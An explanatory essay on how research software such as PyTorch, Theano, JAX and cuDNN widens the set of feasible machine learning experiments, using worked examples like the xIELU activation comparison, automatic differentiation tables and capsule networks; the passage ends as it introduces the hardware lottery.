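# How research software and tools widen the range of feasible machine learning experiments

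## What makes a machine learning experiment feasible

In machine learning, programs learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Much of the research is trial and error. Researchers change one part of a model, or combine two existing techniques, and measure whether the result is better. Theory is a weak guide to which changes will work, so progress depends on which experiments researchers have the time and money to run, and software strongly affects that. In *Declarative Machine Learning Systems*, Molino and Ré (2021) write that implementing a model once took highly skilled researchers years, and that most developers could now do it in a few lines of code. They believe easy-to-use software has mattered at least as much as hardware to the success of machine learning methods. This ranking is their opinion, since they build such software themselves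 and offer no measurements to support it.

### Swapping one part of a language model

A language model is a program that reads text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It consists of layers of arithmetic that depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. A small model has about a billion of them. Training sets their values. The model predicts the next token of a real text, a formula calculates how wrong the prediction was (the loss), and a procedure called the optimizer adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. To find that direction, the optimizer uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter changes. If raising a parameter would raise the loss, the optimizer lowers that parameter. Training repeats this process tens of thousands of times.

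Inside each layer sits an activation function, a curve that transforms numbers on their way through. Without such curves a deep stack of layers could compute nothing that a single layer could not. One well-known choice, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. There is no shortage of alternatives: *Three Decades of Activations* (2024) is a survey of 400 of them. Huang and Schlag (2024), in *Deriving Activation Functions Using Integration*, proposed another, xIELU, and tested it in about the plainest way possible. They took a standard design with 1.1 billion parameters, swapped the activation function, and compared the results with those of two established functions, SwiGLU and squared ReLU. (SwiGLU needs an extra set of parameters, so they also widened the layers of the other versions to keep the models the same size. Even a one-part swap tends to drag something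 else along.)

For this experiment, someone has to write the code, derive the gradients, make the program run fast, get a trained model, tune the settings, pay for the computing power and interpret the result.

Huang and Schlag's version of xIELU takes fewer than twenty lines in PyTorch, a free library for building neural networks. For a positive input x, the function returns *ax*² + 0.5*x*; for a negative one, it returns *b*(*eˣ* − 1) − *bx* + 0.5*x*, where *a* and *b* are parameters learned separately for each layer. When x is just below zero, computing *eˣ* − 1 loses precision because it subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so the code has to call a special function or keep x away from zero.

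The gradients of xIELU are also simple: 2*ax* + 0.5 on the positive side and *b*(*eˣ* − 1) + 0.5 on the negative side. Huang and Schlag started from the gradients they wanted and integrated them to get the function. But the optimizer needs the gradient of the loss with respect to all 1.1 billion parameters, through 24 layers. PyTorch derives this gradient from the code, so a person who changes one layer doesn't have to correctly redo part of the derivation by hand.

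New ideas start at a disadvantage in speed. Models train on GPUs, chips that carry out thousands of arithmetic operations at once. Each operation runs as a kernel, a small program for the GPU, and the chip can calculate much faster than it can move numbers to and from memory. Engineers therefore fuse several operations into one kernel, which avoids moving intermediate results to memory and back. The report on *BLOOM* (2022), a large open language model, describes an extra addition that takes no additional time when a fused kernel computes it together with the activation function. A new activation function lacks the fused kernels that popular ones have. Huang and Schlag measured 560 milliseconds per training step for xIELU, against 549 for SwiGLU and 534 for squared ReLU. By their count of operations, xIELU should be about as fast as SiLU, an older function that took 540 milliseconds.

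A gap of 2 to 5 percent is tolerable, but xIELU also ran into a more serious problem. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) used it in a pair of Swiss open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the plain Python code failed to compile with certain software versions, which blocked training altogether. Engineers at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, a kind of support few research groups have, traced the fault and wrote a custom kernel. Further work made the kernel about 20 percent faster.

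Slow code can also lead researchers to reject an idea that works. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022) found the activation function SwiGLU slightly better than GELU, the usual choice at the time (an average test score of 42.95 against 42.79). The researchers kept GELU because SwiGLU ran slower. They later traced most of the slowdown to a layer width of 5,456, which does not divide evenly among the GPU's processing units, and recommended SwiGLU for future models. *Training nGPT* (2026) shows more clearly how much such a decision can lose. SwiGLU ran up to 5 percent slower than squared ReLU but reached a loss 1 percent lower, which could be worth 20 to 25 percent of pretraining time.

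Many experiments can start from a model that somebody else has already trained. The researcher fine-tunes it, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of new examples, and this usually takes a small fraction of the compute used for the original training. An experiment that swaps the activation function can't take this shortcut, because parameters trained with one function do not suit another. Huang and Schlag trained every model from scratch, using 125 billion tokens for each model in the main comparison.

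Tuning means finding good values for the settings that training does not learn by itself. The most important is usually the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. A new component may need a different rate from the old one, so comparing them at the old one's best rate is unfair to the new one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) re-tested a decade of improvements to language models. It tried eight learning rates at each of eleven model sizes for each of four designs, which took 352 short training runs just to choose the rates. Huang and Schlag list one peak learning rate for all their main runs at 1.1 billion parameters. This takes far less compute, but it leaves open whether another rate would have narrowed the gap.

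The computing time they needed can be estimated from their settings. A run took 70,000 steps on 88 GPUs. If each step was as fast as in their speed test, one run lasted about eleven hours and used some 960 GPU-hours, and the four functions they compared at this size (the fourth was a variant of xIELU that needs less computation) used roughly 3,700 in total. Training starts from random numbers, so two runs of the same experiment differ a little. Careful researchers therefore repeat each run with several random seeds, which multiplies the computing time. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) used three seeds for most of its models. A single run of its model with 259 million parameters took 28 GPU-hours on short stretches of text and 83 on long ones.

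After 125 billion tokens, xIELU had a loss of 2.323, compared with 2.337 for squared ReLU and 2.353 for SwiGLU. For the first 20 billion tokens, though, xIELU had been behind SwiGLU, so a comparison at that point would have reversed their ranking. In separate runs of only 4 billion tokens, with other settings, xIELU finished slightly ahead. Short runs can also show differences that later disappear. In *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers* (2026), two model designs each did better with a different optimizer after 5 billion tokens, but by 30 billion the difference had vanished. The lower loss also didn't settle which function was better in use. When Huang and Schlag gave 3-billion-parameter models a set of standard tests, xIELU averaged 39.7 and SwiGLU 39.6. xIELU did better at recalling facts and SwiGLU at some kinds of common-sense reasoning. Interpreting such mixed results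 takes time too.

### The feasible set

An experiment requires computing power and human time to build, run and interpret it. A researcher's feasible set is all the experiments he or she could run with the time, skill, money and computing power available.

The range of feasible experiments varies enormously from person to person. The xIELU comparison was feasible for two researchers with time on a Swiss supercomputer. A student with a single GPU of the same kind would need forty days for one of the runs and about five months for all four. Testing all 400 activation functions in the survey the same way would take around 380,000 GPU-hours, which is out of reach for nearly every university group, although the largest Apertus model alone used over 6 million. Researchers can also make an experiment feasible by asking a smaller question. Gundlach and colleagues worked with models of at most 29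 million parameters, and their final experiments fitted into three days on eight GPUs of an older type.

A tool that reduces the time, money or skill an experiment requires can help in two ways. On what economists call the intensive margin, people do experiments they would have done anyway, but faster or more cheaply. On the extensive margin, they do experiments they would not have done without the tool. The same tool can work on different margins for different people. Automatic gradients save an expert in calculus an afternoon, while they let a student who could never have derived the gradients correctly run an experiment that was previously impossible for them. In both cases, the experiment's other requirements remain and limit the total gain, because a bottleneck at any stage of research can hold back the whole process, as Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) point out in *AI in Science*.

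### More combinations than anyone can test

Many of the available experiments combine existing components into new methods. In *Recombinant Growth*, the economist Martin Weitzman (1998) builds a theory of economic growth on the same idea. He treats new ideas as reconfigured old ones and compares the process to an agricultural station breeding new plants by crossing existing varieties.

From n components, n(n − 1)/2 different pairs can be formed, so 10 components give 45 pairs and 20 give 190. Doubling the number of components roughly quadruples the number of pairs. The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* applies this to 100 ideas, which make 4,950 pairs. If 1 percent of those pairs work, they yield 49 new ideas, which can be paired in turn. Growth looks unremarkable for several rounds and then speeds up sharply, reaching 153 million untested pairs in the sixth round. At a million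 dollars a test, the entire US economic output of 2020 could have paid for 21 million tests.

Weitzman's main conclusion is that growth is ultimately limited by our capacity to turn an abundance of potential ideas into usable ones. A pair of ideas adds nothing if nobody has the resources to test the combination. This is the best reason to expect research tools to matter. If good ideas were scarce, experiments that need fewer resources would mostly let researchers finish sooner.

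The pair formula fits machine learning only roughly. Two activation functions compete for the same place in a network, so they do not normally form a pair. But real models combine many parts at once, and if each of 20 components can be included or left out, there are over a million possible designs.

Researchers cannot reliably skip most combinations of improvements by testing each one alone and multiplying the gains. Gundlach and colleagues measured each improvement as the factor by which it cut the computing power needed to reach a given loss, and most gave less than a factor of two. Multiplied together, the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold reduction compared with an older type of network, but the actual combination gave a 7.9-fold reduction. The improvements overlap or interfere with each other, and researchers have to test the combination to find out by how much.

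### What happens when the cost halves

*Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2023) describes the sensible procedure for a researcher who wants one success. The researcher ranks the combinations by their chance of working and tests down the list for as long as the expected value of a test at least covers its cost. The example here differs only in that the researcher wants every available improvement and so does not stop at the first.

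Suppose a researcher has twelve ideas. Their expected values (the chance of success times the payoff), in thousands of dollars, are 100, 60, 40, 30, 24, 18, 15, 13, 11, 8, 6 and 4. The researcher tests an idea only if its expected value exceeds the cost of testing it. A new tool cuts that cost from $20,000 to $10,000.

| | Cost of 20 per test | Cost of 10 per test |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas tried | 5 | 9 |
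| Total expected value | 254 | 311 |
| Total spent | 100 | 90 |
| Value minus spending | 154 | 221 |

The number of experiments rises by 80 percent, but their expected value rises by only 22 percent. Every newly feasible idea is worth between 10 and 20, because any idea worth more was already feasible. Each new idea is therefore worth less than any idea tried before, so a count of experiments overstates the gain. Of the net gain of 67, 50 comes from the intensive margin, because the five old experiments each cost 10 less. The other 17 comes from the extensive margin, which is the newly added experiments.

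The same pattern holds under a tight budget. A researcher with a budget of 60 could run three tests before and six after, and the expected value rises from 200 to 272.

This assumes that researchers can rank ideas well. If they couldn't tell which ideas would work, the ones below the line would be worth as much on average as the ones above it, and doubling the number of experiments would double the value. Machine learning researchers are somewhere between these two cases. In the study of attention-only models, removing one normalization step (which keeps numbers inside the network within bounds) made training break down completely, and none of the predictions made for the study included this result. Averages also hide unlikely ideas with large payoffs. An idea with one chance in a thousand of paying 15 million dollars has an expected value of 15 on this scale and is tested only after the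 cost has fallen. It will probably fail, but if it succeeds, it is worth more than everything else on the list.

### Three meanings of "wider"

Saying that a tool widens research can mean that people run more experiments, more varied experiments, or experiments nobody would have run before.

The number of experiments is the easiest to measure. One can count training runs in a computing cluster's logs, or papers, or results per researcher per month. It is also the least informative, both for the reason in the table and because it can include tuning runs as separate experiments. Gundlach and colleagues used 352 tuning runs only to choose learning rates for one study, but these would appear in a log as 352 experiments.

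Judging variety requires some measure of how far apart ideas are. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), an economic model of research with AI assistance, assigns a distance to every pair of ideas and makes discovery less likely as that distance grows. It examines whether AI draws researchers toward radical or incremental combinations. Observing variety in practice requires records of what people combined. *CHIMERA* (2025) is a database of such records, drawn from passages in which scientists describe combining ideas, and can be searched for, say, robotics ideas inspired by zoology. Its weakness for this purpose is that it covers only what researchers chose to write up. Failed combinations rarely appear in papers, and a tool that makes testing easier should produce many of them.

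Experiments that nobody would have run without the tool make up the extensive margin. They are the hardest thing to measure because this requires a comparison with a world in which the tool did not exist. The strongest evidence would come from comparing similar researchers with and without the tool, preferably where chance or an accident of timing determined who got it. Asking people is easier, as the AI company Anthropic did with its own staff, but they have to guess what they would otherwise have done. The first publication of a combination is weak evidence, since someone might have tried it the following year with the old tools.

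These are the measures to apply to each tool, from automatic differentiation to coding agents. A tool can do well on one and badly on another. For example, software that makes it trivial to try a thousand learning rates multiplies the number of experiments but adds almost nothing to their variety.

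## Automatic differentiation frameworks: Theano, PyTorch and JAX

Huang and Schlag needed two short formulas for the gradient of xIELU, and PyTorch computed the rest. Before such software was common, researchers would invent a model, derive its gradient on paper, code the formulas and pass them to a standard optimizer, as Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues describe in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (2015, revised until 2018). The work was slow and easy to get wrong. A wrong gradient is also hard to notice, because the program usually keeps running and the network may still learn, but less well than it should, which can make a good idea look bad.

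### SN, a simulator from 1988

Two French researchers, Léon Bottou and Yann LeCun, built one of the first tools to make this easier. In *SN* (1988, English translation 2024), they write that the core of a neural network program often fits in a few lines, but the code around it, such as displays, test procedures and descriptions of irregular networks, takes time to write. Users of their simulator described the network and directed the training in Lisp, which is flexible but slow. Routines in C did the arithmetic on cells and connections, which took most of the computing time. Two lines of Lisp could build a network with 400 input cells, 50 hidden cells and 76 outputs.

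SN made it easy to rearrange existing parts, including groups of connections that share one weight. Adding a new kind of cell generally meant writing C code, because the routines for cells and connections were in C and support for several types of cell was still only planned. Researchers nevertheless used SN to develop convolutional networks for recognizing images, according to Bottou's *Neuristique s.a.*, a short history of the company that sold it. A handwriting reader based on SN processed about 10 percent of all US cheques for more than ten years.

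### A gradient worked forwards and backwards

Automatic differentiation computes exact derivatives of a program by applying the chain rule to each of its operations. This works because a computer carries out even a complicated calculation as a series of operations, such as additions, multiplications and logarithms, that each have a simple derivative.

Baydin and colleagues use the example y = ln(x₁) + x₁x₂ − sin(x₂), with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 5. Computing y takes five operations. For each step, the table lists the value, then the derivatives from forward mode and reverse mode, the two ways of applying the chain rule.

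| Step | Value | Forward mode: change per unit of x₁ | Forward mode: change per unit of x₂ | Reverse mode: change in y per unit of this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5.5 |
| x₂ | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1.716 |
| a = ln(x₁) | 0.693 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| b = x₁x₂ | 10 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| c = sin(x₂) | −0.959 | 0 | 0.284 | −1 |
| d = a + b | 10.693 | 5.5 | 2 | 1 |
| y = d − c | 11.652 | 5.5 | 1.716 | 1 |

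Forward mode goes down the table and computes, alongside each value, the rate at which that value changes as x₁ changes. This rate is 1 for x₁ itself and 0 for x₂. The derivative of ln(x) is 1/x, so a changes at a rate of 1/2. By the product rule, b changes at 1 × 5 + 2 × 0 = 5. The sine does not depend on x₁, so its rate is 0. The rate for y is therefore 1/2 + 5 − 0 = 5.5. The derivative with respect to x₂ requires a second pass, which starts with rates of 0 for x₁ and 1 for x₂ and gives 2 − 0.284 = 1.716.

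Reverse mode first runs the program normally and stores the values. It then works up the table from the bottom, calculating the rate at which y changes with each value. This rate is 1 for y itself. Since y = d − c, it is 1 for d and −1 for c, and since d = a + b, it is also 1 for a and b. The input x₂ affects y through the sine, which contributes −1 × cos(5) = −0.284, and through the product, which contributes 1 × 2 = 2, for a total of 1.716. For x₁, the product contributes 1 × 5 and the logarithm 1 × 1/2, for a total of 5.5, so a single backward pass gives both derivatives.

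Differentiating an operation requires only its own derivative rule and the derivative passed back from the next step. The rule for multiplication, for example, is the same in every program. A library with rules for 20 components can therefore differentiate all of the million or so designs they allow, without anyone having to derive anything for a new combination.

Computer algebra systems also differentiate automatically, but they produce a formula that can be exponentially longer than the original. They also need a closed-form expression as input, which rules out most programs with loops and branches. Automatic differentiation works on the numbers from one run, so it only has to follow the path the program took.

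### What a gradient costs

The crudest way to get a gradient is by finite differences. The researcher nudges one parameter, runs the whole model again and measures the change in the loss. With a million parameters, this takes a million and one runs. Forward mode is exact but also needs one pass per parameter. Reverse mode computes the entire gradient in less than six times the operations of a single run, typically two to three times, however many parameters there are. Baydin and colleagues timed all three methods on a function from physical chemistry. As the number of variables rose from 1 to 50, the time taken, as a multiple of the function's own running time, grew from 1.1 to 28.6 for finite differences, from 1.3 to 7.7 for forward mode and from 1.5 to 2.0 for reverse mode.

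A training step for Huang and Schlag's language model took 0.56 seconds. If running the model forwards took a third of that time, a single step using finite differences over all its parameters would take more than six years.

Backpropagation, which people used to code by hand for neural networks, is a special case of reverse mode and takes about as much computation. The efficiency therefore comes from an algorithm much older than the frameworks. Seppo Linnainmaa published it in 1970, and machine learning researchers reinvented it several times. The frameworks reduce the human time and skill required. Baydin and colleagues think the field could have had this benefit earlier, and blame the delay partly on two research communities that hardly knew of each other's work.

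Reverse mode has a price in memory. To go backwards through the multiplication in the table, the computer still needs the 2 and the 5. In a network it has to keep the intermediate results of every layer until the backward pass reaches them, and in the worst case this storage grows in proportion to the number of operations. Programs can save memory by discarding some of these results and computing them again when needed. In one case that Baydin and colleagues cite, this cut memory use by up to 95 percent and added 33 percent to the computing time. (The technique is called checkpointing, but it has nothing to do with the saved copies of a model that go by the name of checkpoints.)

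Some models remained difficult to train, such as networks that make a random choice between separate options, like turning left or right. A small change in a parameter does not change the chosen option by a small amount, so the chain rule cannot provide a useful gradient through that choice. Researchers can still estimate a gradient from many random trials, but the general method gives very noisy estimates.

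### Theano and gradients of gradients

Theano, which a laboratory at the University of Montreal began developing in 2008, brought much of this to machine learning researchers who worked in Python. In *Theano*, Al-Rfou, Alain and colleagues (2016) explain how it works. The user writes a calculation with symbols in place of numbers. Theano stores it as a graph, a network of variables and operations, and adds further operations for the gradient. It then simplifies the graph and translates it into fast code for an ordinary processor or a GPU before accepting any data. Because the compiler has the whole calculation in advance, it can remove duplicate work and rewrite expressions that lose precision.

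In Theano, a gradient is another expression in the graph, so the user can differentiate it again. This makes certain meta-learning experiments easy. The goal in these experiments is to find starting parameters that do well on a new task after a little training, rather than parameters that do well on one task, as in ordinary training.

Suppose a model has one parameter, w, which starts at 0. The loss on some practice examples is (w − 1)², so the gradient is −2, and a training step of size 0.1 moves w to 0.2. If the loss on the test examples is (w − 2)², its gradient at 0.2 is −3.6. To improve the starting point, the researcher also needs to know how far the end point moves when the starting point moves. The end point is w − 0.1 × 2(w − 1), which moves by 0.8 for every unit the starting point moves, so the gradient for the starting point is −3.6 × 0.8 = −2.88.

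The 0.8 depends on the second derivative of the practice loss. A model with a million parameters has a trillion second derivatives, and deriving a usable procedure by hand for each new design would be laborious. Applying automatic differentiation twice gives the required product without writing out the trillion numbers, and the computation grows only in proportion to the number of parameters.

Theano is poorly suited to computations whose steps vary with the data. Its graph is fixed before the data arrive and contains no cycles, so it cannot include an ordinary loop. The user can copy the loop's contents into the graph once per repetition, but only if the number of repetitions is known beforehand. For other cases, Theano has an operation called Scan, which packs an entire loop into one node with its own graph inside. Early versions of Google's TensorFlow, released in 2015, worked in much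 the same way. *A Comparative Survey of PyTorch vs TensorFlow for Deep Learning* (Ba Alawi, 2025) reports that they were also awkward to debug, because errors often appeared only when the finished graph ran, far from the line of Python that had caused them.

### PyTorch and networks that change shape

PyTorch, which Facebook released in 2016, runs each line of the program immediately and records the operations. When the user asks for a gradient, it works backwards through this record. The next example gets a new record, which may be completely different. Paszke, Lerer and colleagues (2019), in *PyTorch*, credit earlier libraries, including Chainer and DyNet, with this approach, and see their own contribution as making it fast. They were willing to give up 10 percent of speed for a much simpler tool, but not 50 percent. Most of PyTorch's core is written in C++, and while the GPU is busy with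 one operation, Python can queue the next ones.

This makes it easy to build a network whose shape depends on its input. Suppose a researcher wants a model to follow the grammar of a sentence, combining words into phrases and phrases into larger ones. The tree varies from sentence to sentence, so the network must too. In PyTorch, the researcher can write a short function that calls itself on each branch. With a fixed graph, the researcher has to convert every tree to a common format or build the traversal from special loop operations, which is a lot of work for an idea that may well fail.

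Recording also simplifies experiments with unusual training procedures. A generative adversarial network, for example, consists of two networks with opposing goals. One produces fake data, such as images, and the other tries to tell it from real data. Paszke and colleagues show a simplified training step for such a pair in nine lines of code. If something goes wrong, the researcher can print any intermediate number or stop the program with a standard debugger.

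Specialists could already build such models before PyTorch appeared in 2016. Baydin and colleagues list several networks with elaborate program-like structures, including the 2014 neural Turing machine, which reads from and writes to an external memory. The gain on the extensive margin therefore went mainly to people with less time or less programming skill.

### JAX and a gradient for every example

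JAX, a later library from Google, treats differentiation as one of several operations that turn one function into another. Given a function that computes a loss, *grad* returns a function that computes its gradient. *vmap* takes a function written for one example and returns one that processes a whole batch, and *jit* returns a compiled version that runs faster. Because each result is also a function, a researcher can apply one transformation to the output of another.

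Some experiments need a separate gradient for each training example. One method for protecting the privacy of people in the training data, for example, caps each example's gradient before adding them up, so that no single person can influence the model too much. Normal training doesn't provide these separate gradients, because it adds up the loss over a batch of examples and runs reverse mode once, which yields only the total gradient. If three examples have gradients of −4, 1 and 3 for some parameter, the total is 0, which hides the differences between them.

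Computing a separate gradient for each example, one at a time, leaves most of a GPU idle. In JAX, the researcher writes the loss for one example, then uses one line of code to apply *grad*, which gives the gradient for that example, and *vmap*, which runs the calculation for many examples in parallel. This may need a lot of memory, since 100 examples and a million parameters produce 100 million gradient values.

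JAX's transformations are designed for functions that depend only on their inputs and change nothing else. To compile a function, *jit* runs it once with stand-ins for the numbers. An ordinary Python branch that depends on one of those numbers therefore fails, and the user needs a special operation instead, much as in Theano. The libraries have also adopted features from each other. TensorFlow switched to immediate execution by default in 2019, and PyTorch has added a compiler and its own versions of *grad* and *vmap*. Operations that lack a well-tuned kernel still run slower in all of these libraries.

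### How much did the frameworks change?

Code length is the easiest evidence to produce. The chapter *Convolutional Neural Networks (LeNet)* in the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning defines LeNet-5, a 1990s convolutional network for reading handwritten digits, in nine lines of PyTorch. The training code takes a few dozen more lines, one of which computes the gradient. But standard networks have had short descriptions for decades, and SN needed only two lines for a simpler network in 1988. The number of unusual networks with short descriptions has grown more, and counting the lines of LeNet-5 doesn't measure that growth.

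Claims about time saved have a similar problem. 1Cademy's *Productivity Gains in Deep Learning Implementation*, a study note linked to the same textbook, states that work which once took months now takes minutes, and gives building and improving SN as its example of the old work. But that compares making a tool in 1988 with using one today. Making today's tools also takes a great deal of work. Chen, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the OSS Communities of Deep Learning Frameworks*, counted 2,792 people who had contributed code to PyTorch by August 2022. A fair comparison would time the same researcher building the same new model in SN and in PyTorch. Neither the 1Cademy note nor the similar claim by Molino and Ré rests on such a test. Bottou and LeCun reported only that, in their experience, SN had significantly reduced development time. These tools almost certainly save time,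 but nobody has a reliable figure for how much.

Adoption figures are more solid, but they measure only how widely a framework was used. In 2019 Horace He, a researcher at Cornell University, analyzed five leading AI conferences. The Batch's *Clash of the Frameworks* reports his finding that PyTorch use had risen by an average of 275 percent over 2018, while TensorFlow use had slipped by about 0.5 percent. Such percentages depend heavily on the starting point, and PyTorch was then very young. In absolute terms, Paszke and colleagues report that 296 papers submitted to the ICLR 2019 conference mentioned PyTorch. By 2023 PyTorch appeared in about 80 percent of the papers at the NeurIPS conference that named a framework. This last figure deserves some caution because it comes from the website Papers with Code by way of Ba Alawi, whose own chart of adoption is only a placeholder.

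Other counts favour TensorFlow. He found more job advertisements for TensorFlow skills, and Chen and colleagues found that its stars on the code-sharing site GitHub grew 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch's. Researchers and companies evidently wanted different things. Researchers could have kept using TensorFlow for free, so their preference for PyTorch is decent evidence that they found it more convenient. It is weak evidence that PyTorch made more experiments feasible, because researchers who switched from TensorFlow could already get gradients automatically, and a paper that mentions PyTorch may describe an experiment they would have done anyway. None of these counts measures the variety of ideas people tried.

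Even with a good measure of variety, we could not tell how much the frameworks contributed, because too much else changed in the same years. Paszke and colleagues describe automatic differentiation as one of four trends behind modern deep learning, along with array programming, free Python software and GPUs. Molino and Ré add better algorithms and better systems for storing large datasets. Interest in the field was also growing, and a larger number of researchers will try more ideas whatever software they use.

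Chen and colleagues applied a statistical method for inferring causes to several years of data and concluded that PyTorch's popularity drew new programmers into its core team. If so, better tools increase research activity, which in turn improves the tools, and a chart in which both rise together cannot separate the two effects.

The fate of Lush, the last descendant of SN, suggests that it may not make sense to divide the credit among the factors. Lush had automatic differentiation and a flexible programming language long before PyTorch, but Bottou writes that its lack of GPU support has made it less relevant. A GPU without convenient software would also have been of little use to most researchers. When an experiment needs both, the lack of either can prevent it. Since the frameworks were free to download, there is also no comparable group of researchers who had to do without them, so the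 cleaner evidence comes from other research tools.

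## GPU libraries: cuDNN, capsule networks and FlashAttention

Lush fell behind because it could not use GPUs. But a GPU does not make every calculation fast. One program can take five times as long as another to compute the same result on the same chip, usually because the slower program moves more data.

### Arithmetic and memory traffic

A GPU runs thousands of threads, or strands of a program, at once. Each thread might compute a single number of the output. The threads run on separate processing units. The A100, a common research GPU in the early 2020s, has 108 of these, each with 192 kilobytes of fast memory beside it. The units also share a slower main memory of 40 or 80 gigabytes. In *FlashAttention*, Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022) put its speed at 1.5 to 2 terabytes a second, compared with about 19 for the on-chip memory.

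Suppose a layer multiplies two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices and applies ReLU to the result. The multiplication takes about 137 billion operations and moves at least three matrices, two in and one out. ReLU takes one operation per number, 17 million in all, and moves two matrices. The multiplication does about 8,000 times as much arithmetic but moves only 1.5 times as much data. Its speed depends on the arithmetic (it is compute-bound). The speed of ReLU depends almost entirely on memory (it is memory-bound), so faster arithmetic would barely speed it up. Fusing ReLU and the multiplication into one kernel helps a lot, though less in training, because the backward pass needs many of the intermediate results and the kernel still has to write them to memory.

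The size of the matrices also matters, because larger ones need more operations for each number moved. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about 2n³ operations and moves 3n² numbers, which is 2n/3 operations per number. That is 2,731 when n is 4,096 and only 2.7 when n is 4. Large matrix multiplications suit GPUs so well that manufacturers have added Tensor Cores, units that only multiply blocks of matrices. Programmers who can rewrite an operation as a large matrix multiplication get all of this speed without extra work.

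### Convolution as matrix multiplication

AlexNet, the image-recognition network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, ran on GPU code that Alex Krizhevsky wrote by hand. The network's main operation was convolution, which slides a small filter across an image. At each position, it multiplies the filter's numbers by the pixels underneath and adds up the products.

A convolution can be computed as a matrix multiplication. For example, a two-by-two filter with 1 in the top left and bottom right corners and 0 in the others fits in four positions on an image with rows 1 2 3, 4 5 6 and 7 8 9. It covers the pixels (1, 2, 4, 5), (2, 3, 5, 6), (4, 5, 7, 8) and (5, 6, 8, 9). If each of these patches becomes a column of a matrix and the filter becomes the row (1, 0, 0, 1), multiplying the row by the matrix gives all four outputs, 6, 8, 12 and 14. Extra filters add rows to the filter matrix, and extra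 images add columns to the patch matrix. *cuDNN* (Chetlur, Woolley and colleagues, 2014) gives an example with two filters and three input channels, in which a 2-by-12 matrix multiplies a 12-by-4 one.

The drawback is that the patch matrix repeats pixels. Pixel 5 appears in all four patches, and with an 11-by-11 filter a pixel can appear 121 times. Writing out the full matrix takes a lot of memory and time. cuDNN, a free library from the chip maker NVIDIA, avoids this by assembling each block of the matrix in on-chip memory just before multiplying it.

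Before cuDNN, frameworks such as Theano, Torch and Caffe each had their own kernels, which their developers had to retune for every new generation of chips. Krizhevsky's later code, cuda-convnet2, was fast on large batches of images but slow on batches of 64 or fewer. cuDNN ran at 0.8 to 2.25 times the speed of cuda-convnet2, with the biggest advantage on small batches. cuDNN also worked well on a newer GPU without retuning. Adding it to Caffe made training a standard network 36 percent faster, and users didn't have to change their models.

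A laboratory that already used Caffe could now run the same kinds of experiments more efficiently. Framework developers saved the most work because they no longer needed an expert in GPU programming to offer fast convolutions. But the first version of cuDNN supported only a few operations. Chetlur and colleagues left one-dimensional and three-dimensional convolutions for future work, along with layers that use a different filter at every position. Researchers who wanted those had to write their own kernel or accept slower code, and each improvement to the standard operations made their ideas look slower by comparison.

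### The capsule network case

Capsule networks, which Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2017, are the best-known example of this problem. In an ordinary convolutional network, a single number measures how strongly a feature is present at a given point in the image. A capsule is a group of numbers that can represent the feature's other properties too, such as its orientation. Capsules in one layer predict the state of capsules in the next, and a routing procedure strengthens the connections from capsules whose predictions agree. The aim was to fix weaknesses of convolutional networks, such as their trouble with rotated objects.

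In *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019), Paul Barham and Michael Isard describe trying to make convolutional capsules run fast. The basic step in these capsules is multiplying two small matrices instead of two numbers. *How to Accelerate Capsule Convolutions in Capsule Networks* (2021) describes the operation as many of these matrix multiplications, followed by a step that combines the results. If the matrices are 4 by 4 and each multiplication fetches its own data, the chip does fewer than three operations for every number it moves. Barham and Isard report that convolutional capsules ran reasonably well on ordinary processors, but the libraries for GPUs and for Google's own AI chips had no fast kernel for them.

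A compiler could generate the kernel instead. Facebook AI Research (2018) had just released such a tool, Tensor Comprehensions, because writing a fast new layer could take days or weeks of engineering. It tries many versions of a kernel and keeps the fastest. Barham and Isard tested such compilers on an ordinary convolution, and after an hour's search the code was still eight times slower than it should have been. In another test, Tensor Comprehensions produced a faster kernel than a hand-tuned one after about 17 minutes. That wait is tolerable for one kernel, but a model needs many, and a researcher who changes the model may have to search again.

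The easiest and fastest way to build the capsule layer was to combine operations that TensorFlow and PyTorch already supported, but this copied and rearranged about a hundred times more data than the calculation required.

Barham and Isard conclude that the frameworks are excellent for models that rely mainly on a few operations experts have tuned by hand, but poor for research, because models that need other operations hit a "performance cliff". They also think the problem reinforces itself. Kernels for popular operations require data in a fixed layout, so programming languages adapt to these kernels, which leaves little reason to write more flexible ones. For example, they would like to refer to the dimensions of an array by names such as "height" instead of by their order, but this fits badly with kernels that require a particular order.

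This is a position paper that rests heavily on one case, and other work suggests that part of the speed penalty could be removed. Nair and Jiang (2018), in *Accelerating Capsule Networks with Tensor Comprehensions*, used generated kernels to train a capsule network 2.2 times faster. *CapsAcc* (2018) presents a chip designed for capsule networks. In simulation, the chip ran a trained network six times as fast as a well-optimized GPU program, and it ran the step that rescales each capsule's output 172 times as fast. But a dedicated chip should speed up many kinds of network, so the factor of six overstates the handicap specific to capsules. These results don't show whether capsule networks would have won out over their rivals if they had been as fast.

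### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020) calls the general phenomenon the hardware lottery, in a paper titled *The Hardware Lottery*. An idea wins this lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

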